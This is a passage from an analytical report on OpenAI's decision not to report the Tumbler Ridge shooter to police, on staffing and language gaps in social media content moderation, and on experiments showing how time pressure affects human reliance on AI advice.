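Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the referral decision or that the investigators reported to him. They report to Kwon, as does the legal department. He also denied that politics or public relations played any part in the decision. In the remarks NPR quotes, he does not say whether the investigators recommended a police report.

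British Columbia makes the narrower claim that the review team recommended a report and company leaders refused. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that no court has tested the allegations. In its reply to the province, OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was committed to working with governments and police, but did not discuss the decision.

In November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss the suits. They argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, and that they had no duty to warn anyone because neither they nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists, who have such a duty in California. They also pointed out that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That is more relevant to whether anyone could have foreseen this particular attack than to whether the user was dangerous, and OpenAI's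 revised criteria no longer require a user to discuss a target.

### Haste, the threshold or authority

Time pressure poorly explains what happened in the Tumbler Ridge case. Cigna's critics object that its doctors, who signed once every 1.2 seconds, had no time to think, but at OpenAI a dozen employees discussed the case. The plaintiffs claim that the people who read the conversations understood them and drew the right conclusion. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so even a review lasting several weeks would have been fast enough.

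The referral threshold explains more. OpenAI says it would report the same conversations to police under its new criteria, though it did not under the old ones. But O'Leary made this statement 16 days after the shooting, when the company knew how the case had ended and ministers were pressing it for changes. Saying that a rule would catch a known case is easier than showing that reviewers applying it would pick that case out of thousands of unknown ones.

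The plaintiffs allege that the investigators found a "credible" threat, but OpenAI's rule also required the threat to be imminent. Whether the leaders' authority mattered depends on whether the investigators thought the case met both requirements. If they did, leaders with the power to decide overruled the people who had studied the case most closely. If the investigators instead wanted a report that the rule did not call for, the leaders applied the rule as written, and the fault lay in the rule. OpenAI's internal records could show which happened, but they are not public.

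OpenAI's criteria for reporting users to the police seem to have been unsettled. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays the Wall Street Journal's description of a meeting that summer, where employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to decide what the criteria should be. The investigators wanted to report far more users, while the legal team argued for more privacy. They disagreed about how much risk justifies a call to the police and whose view should count, which more time per case would not have resolved.

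Review time could still have mattered, because a reviewer who saw only the flagged days might have judged the user differently from one who had also read the preceding months. The province and the school district put the shooter's full chat history at more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages, which would take about 133 hours to read at two minutes a page. Some of those messages may have been sent after the ban, and it isn't publicly known how much the reviewers read in June 2025. More review time would not have helped with the second account, because the company didn't know about it.

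### From a few dozen police reports to hundreds

News outlets often repeat that OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. The figure comes from Wells's May 2026 Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, which relied on unnamed sources. Mint repeats it as the company's typical rate at the time of the summer meeting.

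Two cases in the Journal's article show how fine the distinctions were. OpenAI told the police about a Tennessee high-school student whose chats looked like preparation for a school shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who role-played a school shooting at length and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. As far as employees know, the Texan has not hurt anyone, but that does not prove the decision was right, since a person with a one-in-ten chance of committing violence would also probably not hurt anyone.

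OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The older rate works out to roughly four to eight a quarter, so referrals have risen at least 25-fold if the two figures count the same thing. The looser criteria probably account for part of the increase, but growth in users and better detection may have contributed too. OpenAI did not break the total down by country or type of threat, or say how many referrals led to charges.

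### Police at the wrong door

OpenAI defended its earlier caution by pointing to the distress that police can cause by arriving unannounced, especially for a young person and their family. Futurism, a technology news site, warned that armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse, and that a malicious user could pose as someone else and type threats to have the police raid that person's home.

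Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that stricter reporting would wrongly flag more users. He compared it to automated searches for child abuse images, which have caught parents who photographed their child in the bath. Because real attackers are rare, they may make up only a small share of the users flagged, even by a careful process.

The disagreement between OpenAI's investigators and lawyers can be put as a simple sum. Let $C$ be the harm of reporting a harmless user and $H$ the harm that a report would prevent if the user is dangerous. Reporting does more good than harm when the probability of danger exceeds

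$$p^* = \frac{C}{C + H}$$

If $H$ is 100 times $C$, the threshold is about 1%, and 99 of every 100 users right at that threshold are harmless. If $H$ is four times $C$, the threshold rises to 20%. Two people who agree on everything in the file can still disagree about whether to call the police if they weigh the two harms differently. $H$ also depends on what the police can do. British Columbia asserts that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting, but no court has yet examined that claim.

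In Florida, OpenAI's software flagged a man's threats to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report based on the German newspaper Bild. In Brazil, Rijo reports, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son spent 54 days in custody after a referral. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI passed on only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to use.

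Errors in these reviews are hard to count even afterwards, because when the police stop a real attack early, the person planning it has not done anything yet and may look like someone reported by mistake.

A reviewer can also err by lifting a restriction. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe claims that its software flagged her former partner's account for "mass casualty weapons", and that the company suspended the account but restored it after a human review. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports that police arrested him in January 2026 over bomb threats and an assault. OpenAI had told her in November that her report about him was "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to investigate, but she says it never followed up. A restored account like this one would look like a corrected mistake in a count of successful appeals.

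### Published counts and missing ones

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for January to June 2026, along with 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests. The page gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The government requests are separate from police referrals, which OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

OpenAI publishes more detail for the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires companies to report on content moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the separate spreadsheets that contain the data, including complaints and median times. Some of the conventions could mislead readers. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions is not the number of users who lost access. It calculates the median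 time for a broad category by taking the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each contains. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 notices with a median of one hour, and two others have ten notices each, with medians of 40 and 50 hours. The reported median for the category would be 40 hours, although about half of all the notices took an hour or less.

Anthropic publishes global counts of its bans, which rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. If users still appealed at the 2024 rate of about 3%, the 11.4 million bans of early 2026 would lead to roughly 370,000 appeals in six months. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 62,000 hours, enough work for some 80 full-time reviewers. Anthropic also reports users to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two such referrals within six weeks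 and criticises the lack of a published threshold for either.

OpenAI's April post, its Trusted Contact announcement and O'Leary's letter do not give the number of safety reviewers, the languages they read, the time they spend on each case or how often they make mistakes. The languages matter because OpenAI assesses users in many countries, and a reviewer who misses a joke or a local reference may mistake a harmless user for a dangerous one, or the reverse.

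*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's answers, for example for flattery. The contractors do this to improve the model, and they don't see usernames. This is the only staffing figure in circulation, but it is for different work and can't be used to estimate how many people review flagged threats.

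OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. According to Rijo, it has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that only people who profit from these safety systems are examining them.

Courts and regulators may obtain more information. The judge in the California cases has ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, with some redactions, on 8 December 2026. The logs should let outsiders judge whether the June 2025 conversations pointed to an imminent attack, but not learn how long the reviewers spent on them or who, if anyone, overruled whom. To find that out, the plaintiffs would need OpenAI's internal review records, which the province counts among the most important evidence, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must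 Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered the company to hand over information about its policies and practices. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, October 2026).

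## Staffing and languages in social media moderation

Social media platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must disclose more about their reviewers than OpenAI has. At least every six months, they must publish a report that details their moderation teams' qualifications and languages, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. These reports and a large study of hate speech on Twitter (now X) suggest that a post's chance of competent human review depends heavily on its language.

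### Routing by language and urgency

Facebook's software, like that of other large platforms, has to identify a post's language before choosing a queue. *User Languages and the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the moderation software vendor Checkstep, describes combining automatic language detection with what the platform knows about the user. It warns that detection becomes much less precise when two languages are closely related. A post with the wrong label goes to a reviewer who can't read it. That reviewer can either guess or pass the post on, which adds to the waiting time.

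Within a queue, the platform can rank posts by how harmful they look and how many people they are reaching. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, use a simple ranking of this kind to simulate a review team:

$$S = h \times \log(1 + e)$$

Here $h$ is a classifier's hatefulness score between 0 and 1, and $e$ is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. With natural logarithms, a tweet with a hatefulness score of 0.5 and 100 interactions gets 2.3. Reviewers see it before a tweet with a hatefulness score of 0.9 and three interactions, which gets 1.2. A tweet with no interactions gets zero, whatever its hatefulness score.

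The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have recognised for their expertise in illegal content. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that Facebook counted only 1,116 actions that began with a trusted flagger in the second half of 2025, against about 155,000 that began with other reports of illegal content. Facebook took about 172 million actions on its own initiative under its terms and conditions.

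### Daily loads and targets

The best-known figure for a moderator's workload, 600 to 800 items a day, comes from *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report mainly about Facebook from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, this leaves 36 to 48 seconds per item. YouTube told Digital Trends that its moderators may review content for no more than five hours a day. With the same workload, they would have only 23 to 30 seconds per item. Limiting hours to protect moderators therefore gives them less time for each item unless their daily quota also falls.

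Facebook and Instagram had about 15,000 moderators in 2020, most of them contractors, according to Marketplace's *Can 15,000 moderate the content of 2 billion?* (2020). Barrett wanted Facebook to double that number and employ the moderators itself. He is an advocate as well as a researcher, and discloses in *It's Past Time to Take Social Media Content Moderation In-House* that he filed an affidavit for plaintiffs suing Facebook in Nairobi.

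The outside firms that employ contract moderators also run call centres and back-office billing, according to NYU Stern, and some operate in the Philippines, India, Latvia and Kenya. An employer can measure a moderator's speed exactly because software records every decision, but measuring accuracy requires a second person to repeat some of the work. If an auditor rechecks 50 decisions a month from a moderator who is right 90% of the time, chance alone would move the monthly score between about 82% and 98%. A moderator who slows down to be more careful will have a lower measured speed but may see no gain in the accuracy score for months.

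Platforms also have targets for how soon they respond. TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the EU in the second half of 2025, covering 30,128 items. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok Publishes First Report on EU Hate Speech Removal* gives a median response time of 3.05 hours. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. These figures combine waiting time with review time, so they don't show how long each review took and can't be compared with Barrett's.

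### Why counts of moderators mislead

The EU reports list moderators by language, but one person can appear under several languages. Meta reported that all its moderators were proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. Its platforms Facebook and Instagram share these moderators, so adding the two platforms' figures would count everyone twice. X listed more English-proficient moderators than it had in total, which Trujillo and colleagues treat as an error. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators with no particular language and did not explain what they do.

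Some moderators also spend part of their time on posts from outside the EU, as Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers do. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) notes that moderators outside Europe help with EU content in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and that some moderators in Europe work in Turkish or Arabic.

Suppose a platform has 300 moderators who all read English, and 100 of them also read Spanish. Its report would list 300 moderators for English and 100 for Spanish, counting the Spanish readers twice. If the Spanish readers spend half their time on Latin American posts, Spanish speakers in the EU have the equivalent of 50 moderators. Hate speech accounted for 31% of X's manual moderation decisions in 2024. At that share, about 15 of the 50 would be available for hate speech in Spanish.

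"At least one moderator" is a weak guarantee for a language, because one person working 40 hours a week is absent for about three-quarters of the week. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024. The company had reduced its English, French and German staff and added moderators who were not assigned to a specific language.

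Staff numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the amount of work in each language, and the EU's data on this are limited. Platforms have to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, but *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that only Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com, none of which is a social network, filled in the language of the content.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares moderator numbers with the volume of posts in each language. Relative to that volume, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and only 7.5% as many on X. The Media Leader reports that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. YouTube gave most of the languages it covered proportionally more moderators than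 it gave English.

Many moderators who read Spanish or Arabic also read English, so counting them under each language may exaggerate the English advantage. But double counting would have to be extensive to explain a gap of more than ten to one.

### Hate speech that stayed on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues tested what Twitter's moderation achieved. They began with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. From these they sampled original tweets in eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and from four countries where Twitter is largely in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). For each of these 12 groups, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and 15,000 with probability proportional to early engagement, for a total of 540,000.

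Three native or near-native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, using Twitter's policy at the time. A tweet had to attack a protected group, such as a religion or nationality, to count as hateful, while other insults counted as offensive. The annotators agreed only moderately. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 overall, 0.65 for Turkish and 0.36 for Spanish. The lead author then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful.

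On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Across the eight languages, that came to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day, about 11,000 of them violent.

Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. The researchers could not tell whether Twitter or the user had deleted a tweet, but they could identify account suspensions, which removed 8.6% of the tweets. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets, not counting any it removed in the first ten minutes.

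Hateful tweets were about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, though the uncertainty range includes zero. Compared with neutral tweets, scams were 29 points more likely to disappear and adult content was 17 points more likely. Violent hateful tweets were as likely to disappear as other hateful tweets, and popular hateful tweets were, if anything, less likely to. Moderators who prioritized the most harmful posts should have produced the opposite pattern.

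Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after the sample day and later cut its moderation staff. The researchers attribute most of the weak enforcement to the earlier team, because even blatant calls for violence had stayed up through that team's last month. Excluding accounts that Musk's management had reinstated did not change the results.

### What more reviewers could achieve

Software could not do the job alone. The researchers tried widely used open classifiers, Google's Perspective API, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and each either flagged too many harmless tweets or missed too much hate. Much of the difficulty came from tweets that were rude but attacked no protected group, which made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores.

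The classifiers were better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. With 0.29% of tweets hateful, flag precision in that slice would be roughly 4.5%, so reviewers would dismiss about 21 of every 22 tweets they opened. They would still read far fewer tweets for each hateful one they found than if they searched at random.

The simulation uses the basic staffing calculation, but counts each tweet once for every person who reviews it. Tonneau and colleagues assume that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators review each tweet, so each moderator adds about 267 tweets a day to the team's capacity. They took the hourly rate from the top of Barrett's range because tweets are short.

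For current staffing, they used the numbers X reported for August to October 2023 and assigned 31% of each language's moderators to hate speech. At that level, review would prevent 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages for which X gave numbers. English, French and German did reasonably well. The results for the three other languages were close to zero:

| Language | Share of all original tweets | Moderators relative to content (English = 100) | Classifier's average precision | Exposure prevented at reported staffing |
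|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.6% | 100 | 0.11 | Substantial |
| Spanish | 6.7% | 7 | 0.28 | Near zero |
| Arabic | 6.6% | 7 | 0.08 | Near zero |
| Portuguese | 5.4% | 9 | 0.21 | Near zero |

The tweet shares, precision and outcomes are from Tonneau and colleagues, and the relative staffing is from The Media Leader. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks hateful tweets above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. Spanish and Portuguese score higher than English, so poor detection can't explain why their speakers get so little protection. The shortage of moderators is a more likely reason, and Arabic has both that shortage and poor detection.

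A larger team could prevent much of the exposure to hate because engagement is concentrated in a small share of hateful tweets. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no reaction in their first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% drew 80% of all engagement with hate. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion, or about $66 million a year. At the study's wage of $20 an hour, this would pay for roughly 1,100 moderator positions, enough to review about 0.6% of English tweets.

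The researchers compare these costs with the largest fines a platform could face. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover, far above the 1.3% cost of moderating English. Moderating German would cost about $21 million, while the German law in force at the time allowed fines of up to €50 million. Moderating all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue, more than the 6% maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act. That estimate is too uncertain to rule out a cost above the British limit.

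The expected cost of a fine is lower than the maximum because a company may not be fined. If X thought it had a one-in-ten chance of the full British penalty in a given year, the expected cost would be 1% of revenue, less than the 1.3% for moderation. The researchers accept that fines change behaviour only if regulators impose them. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules. Its inquiry into how X handles illegal content was still open when the researchers wrote.

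### How the cost changes with the assumptions

Costs rise in proportion to the number of reviewers per tweet and fall in proportion to their speed. These are the study's estimates for preventing 80% of exposure:

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Time per review | Moderators, all eight languages | English, share of revenue | German | All eight, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
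| 3 | 100 | 36 seconds | 21,665 | 1.3% | $20.7 million | 7.9% |
| 3 | 200 | 18 seconds | 10,832 | 0.7% | $10.3 million | 4.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 36 seconds | 7,222 | 0.4% | $6.9 million | 2.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 18 seconds | 3,611 | 0.2% | $3.4 million | 1.3% |

All the alternatives cost less than the main estimate because Tonneau and colleagues chose demanding assumptions and did not test slower reviews. By the same proportions, with three reviewers per tweet, the German bill would reach the €50 million maximum at about 91 seconds per review, and the English bill would reach 10% of revenue at about four and a half minutes. The conclusion for English is therefore quite robust, but the one for German depends on reviewers deciding within about a minute and a half.

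The lower rows overstate the savings. The simulation assumes that the platform acts successfully on every hateful tweet reviewers open, whether three people have 36 seconds each or one person has 18. But the annotators' disagreements suggest that a single reviewer would often reach a different verdict from a panel. If reviewers recognised only 80% of the hateful engagement they were shown, a team sized to prevent 80% of exposure would prevent 64%.

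Wages affect the total cost even more. The study assumes a wage of $20 an hour for English and adjusts it for local living costs elsewhere, to $4.53 for Arabic and $5.88 for Turkish. If all 21,665 positions paid $20, the total cost would rise from 7.9% of revenue to about 25%. German moderation would still cost only about $27 million.

The simulation's timing is also more favorable than a real team's would be. It ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then measures success by that same engagement. A real team would start after those ten minutes and have to predict which tweets would spread.

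Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, including those nobody engages with, is a harder goal. It would cost 16.6% of revenue across the eight languages and 8.2% for English alone. In German, however, it would cost $13.6 million, less than the cost of preventing 80% of exposure.

### Arabic dialects in a single queue

The number of Arabic speakers on a moderation team can be a poor guide to its competence, because many speakers from Egypt or the Gulf find the Maghrebi dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia hard to follow. Maghrebi speakers also often mix in French online or write Arabic words in Latin letters. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights non-profit, studied these dialects separately in its research on moderation in the Global South, alongside Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Over 18 months it interviewed moderators, company representatives and language activists,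 among others, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. It classes all four as "low resource", meaning that developers have too little text to train accurate models.

Moderation of a Moroccan post can fail at three stages. The language detector may label a mixture of Arabic and French written in Latin letters as French and send it to the wrong queue. Even if the label is right, the classifier may have been trained on another dialect. Tonneau and colleagues found only two open hate speech classifiers made specifically for Arabic, and one of them was trained on Egyptian posts. If the platform has one queue for all Arabic, the post may also go to a reviewer from Cairo who misses an insult or mistakes a harmless phrase for one.

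*Think Outside the Data* (2025) describes how platforms leave up harmful posts in languages of the Global South and mistakenly remove benign ones. It argues that more training data would not be enough, because developers designed the usual language models and text-processing methods around English. These work poorly for languages with complex word forms and for posts that switch between languages. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, an article that focuses on Africa, puts more weight on money, arguing that companies assign too few moderators and weaker AI systems to markets that earn them little.

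Machine translation lets a reviewer judge a post in an unfamiliar language, but it can change the verdict. In a survey for *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, participants read posts in either the original Mandarin or English translation and judged whether they broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers rated the harm differently from native Mandarin speakers. Better translation software would reduce this difference if it came from meaning lost in translation, but not if the two groups had different ideas of what is harmful.

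Hiring more Arabic speakers would shorten the queue without necessarily fixing these mistakes. To fix them, a platform would have to record which dialects its moderators know and send them posts in those dialects. The EU's reports are little help to outsiders who want to check this, because their breakdown by language follows the EU's 24 official languages, which do not include Arabic.

### AI in place of moderators

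TikTok has replaced much of its human review with software. It reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 and 5,807 that December, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. In the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, which was 41% fewer than two years earlier but 64 more than in the previous six months. TikTok has 189 million EU users, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), or about 50,000 per moderator.

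Over the same six months, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. The company defends its automation as accurate, saying 97.6% of automated decisions in late 2025 were "confirmed as correct". If that rate held in 2026, about 2.3 million of the 98 million automated removals were mistakes. Few of the affected users would have had a person look at their post unless they complained.

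Other companies have made similar changes. Tonneau and colleagues cite an October 2024 Reuters report that TikTok was cutting hundreds of jobs in Malaysia as it moved towards AI moderation. They argue that platforms want to save money and often present the change as protecting free expression, as in Meta's January 2025 announcement, "More speech and fewer mistakes". Their own results weigh against that justification, since the classifiers they tested both left hate online and flagged legitimate posts when used without human review.

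That objection is strongest for hate speech, where context matters and the classifiers did badly. TikTok's removals also include regulated goods and sexual content, which software may recognise more easily. The 97.6% figure covers all automated decisions, so errors could be much more common in hate speech, or in smaller languages, without changing the average much. TikTok should have published its accuracy for each EU language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that it reported accuracy by country instead.

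The 97.6% also does not account for harmful posts that the software missed. Recall, the share of violating posts that a system catches, is meant to reflect those misses. For posts by users, TikTok reported recall of 94%, Facebook 52% and YouTube 0.15%. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100% after rounding, which is possible despite its 52% recall because nearly all posts are harmless. YouTube's recall figure is so low that it probably measures something different from the others.

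Once automation handles the obvious cases, the remaining moderators have fewer posts to review, but a larger share of those posts need context, a second opinion or knowledge of a dialect. The average review should therefore take longer, and a quota of 600 to 800 items a day would leave too little time.

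## Experiments on review time and accuracy

The harm done by a quota of 600 to 800 posts a day depends on whether moderators judge a post less accurately in 40 seconds than in four minutes. This is hard to tell from platforms' records, because nobody has established the right answer for most items, and reviewers who take longer may have harder ones. In an experiment, researchers can choose items with known answers and decide at random who has a time limit. The results so far suggest that hurried reviewers rely more on the AI. How much this hurts accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

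### Advice before or after a first answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked American adults recruited online to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. One medicine was best and earned a full point, another was acceptable and earned half a point, and the rest earned nothing. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It gave a short reason for each recommendation, which participants could check against the rules.

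In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. The researchers randomly assigned them to get no advice, advice alongside the question, advice only after they had given a first answer, or a mixture. They also randomly assigned some people to see on-screen timers. One timer counted down the 20 minutes, and another showed a recommended 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider when the advice came late. People could go over the 60 seconds, but the digits then turned red.

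Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of faulty recommendations (wrong or merely acceptable) that participants gave as their own final answer.

| AI advice | Timers | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Before the first answer | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Before the first answer | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
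| After the first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After the first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The timers raised overreliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the advice first. Among people who answered first, overreliance rose from 36% to 44%, which could be chance. The two rises differ by 10 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 8.5 points by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, so the data don't quite establish that answering first protects people from the effects of time pressure. In the group that got a mixture of early, late and no advice, overreliance was lower with timers (44%) than without them (50%).

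Scores barely fell under the timers when people had advice, because people who copy advice that is usually right still score well. In a review queue, most of the machine's flags can be wrong, and average scores from a task with a good AI are a poor guide to how accurate reviewers would be there. In the earlier example with a flag precision of 8%, 9,990 of the 10,890 daily flags are mistaken. If reviewers confirmed 59% of those instead of 41%, wrongful actions would rise from about 4,100 to 5,900 a day. These numbers are only an illustration, since reviewers who know that most flags are mistaken would presumably confirm far fewer in both cases.

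Overreliance is also broader than automation bias, since it includes mistakes people would have made without the AI. Unaided scores fell from 0.66 to 0.51 under the timers, so some of the extra agreement with faulty advice may come from participants doing worse on their own.

People who saw the advice first earned about 36 points an hour without timers and 65 with them, but the timers also doubled the points they lost through mistakes, from about 11 to 23 an hour. People who saw the advice later earned about 50 points an hour with timers.

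Reviewers of flagged outputs normally see the software's verdict first, because the flag is what brings the item to them. Getting an independent first answer would mean hiding that verdict until they had responded. Time would still matter when they revised their answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues, who found that people with less time to revise a first answer usually relied on the AI less. A rushed reviewer might therefore accept bad advice seen before answering but ignore good advice seen afterwards.

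### Larger errors at the same rate

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran on half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells and can miss a mutation in a sample with fewer.

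This design comes closer to measuring automation bias because it records what each person thought without the AI. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%), someone who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side of the threshold, the same side as the AI's estimate. In 29 others, correct advice led someone to fix a mistake. Some of the 38 switches might have happened anyway, since estimates made two weeks apart vary, and the study had no group that repeated the task without the AI.

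There were 19 harmful switches among the 280 assessments in each time condition. The countdown could still have caused harm, because with so few cases the uncertainty on the difference is roughly four percentage points in either direction. A true rise from 7% to 11% could have gone unnoticed.

In the cases where people had switched to a wrong answer, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers did not test this difference for significance. The individual errors varied so much that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance among 38 cases.

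There is firmer evidence that people gave the AI more weight. If $I$ is a person's first estimate, $A$ the AI's estimate and $F$ the final one, reliance is

$$R = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

Reliance is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its estimate. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. If a pathologist first says 10% and the AI says 40%, reliance of 0.48 leads to a final estimate of 24.4%, and reliance of 0.54 leads to 26.2%, which is on the other side of the threshold. A shift this small changes the outcome only when the estimate is already near the threshold.

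The AI appeared to help overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But everyone saw the AI's estimates in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Most review queues ask for a yes or a no, so errors don't vary in size as they do when the answer is a percentage. The size of an error matters when the reviewer also sets an amount, such as the length of a suspension or the payment on a claim. A company that logged only right and wrong answers in this experiment would have seen 7% in both conditions and missed the increased reliance.

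The countdown also differed from the time pressure pathologists usually face. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because many specimens are waiting, not because each one is timed. Reviewers with a backlog are in a similar position, so results from a ten-second limit on one image are weak evidence of how they perform in the sixth hour of a shift.

### Less time with better evidence

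A shorter review isn't necessarily worse if software has done some of the searching. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where only 6% of the people sued respond. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can rule for the debt collector by default only if the paperwork meets certain legal requirements. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on a case. The files average around 55 pages, so attorneys would have about 4.4 seconds per page if they read every page.

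The researchers audited 188 default judgments granted by the court and found that 4% of the cases had a defect serious enough to rule out judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the collector should have corrected before judgment. The annotators took 14.1 minutes per case on average. They had detailed instructions as well as more time than the court, so the audit doesn't show that haste caused the court's mistakes.

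In the experiment, 66 law students got 80 minutes of training and then reviewed cases with a limit of ten minutes each. Students randomly assigned to use an AI assistant did half of the 408 case reviews. For each of seven requirements, the assistant recommended an answer and cited the relevant quotations or tables in the file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 12.8 seconds (about 26%) less on each requirement. Over all seven requirements, this implies about 5.8 minutes per case without the assistant and 4.3 with it, close to the court's current pace.

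Students gained most when they would otherwise have had to search several pages. Errors fell by 62% on the charge-off balance, the amount the borrower owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and by 47% on the date of the last payment. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out which kinds of error changed:

| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Missed defects, without → with AI | Valid cases wrongly rejected, without → with AI |
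|---|---|---|---|
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 3 → 2 | 26 → 9 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 7 → 1 | 13 → 18 |

On the charge-off balance, the assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting valid cases. On the amount requested, students missed six fewer defects but rejected about five more valid cases, so accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%. A court that tracked only accuracy would not notice this change, and whether it is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is.

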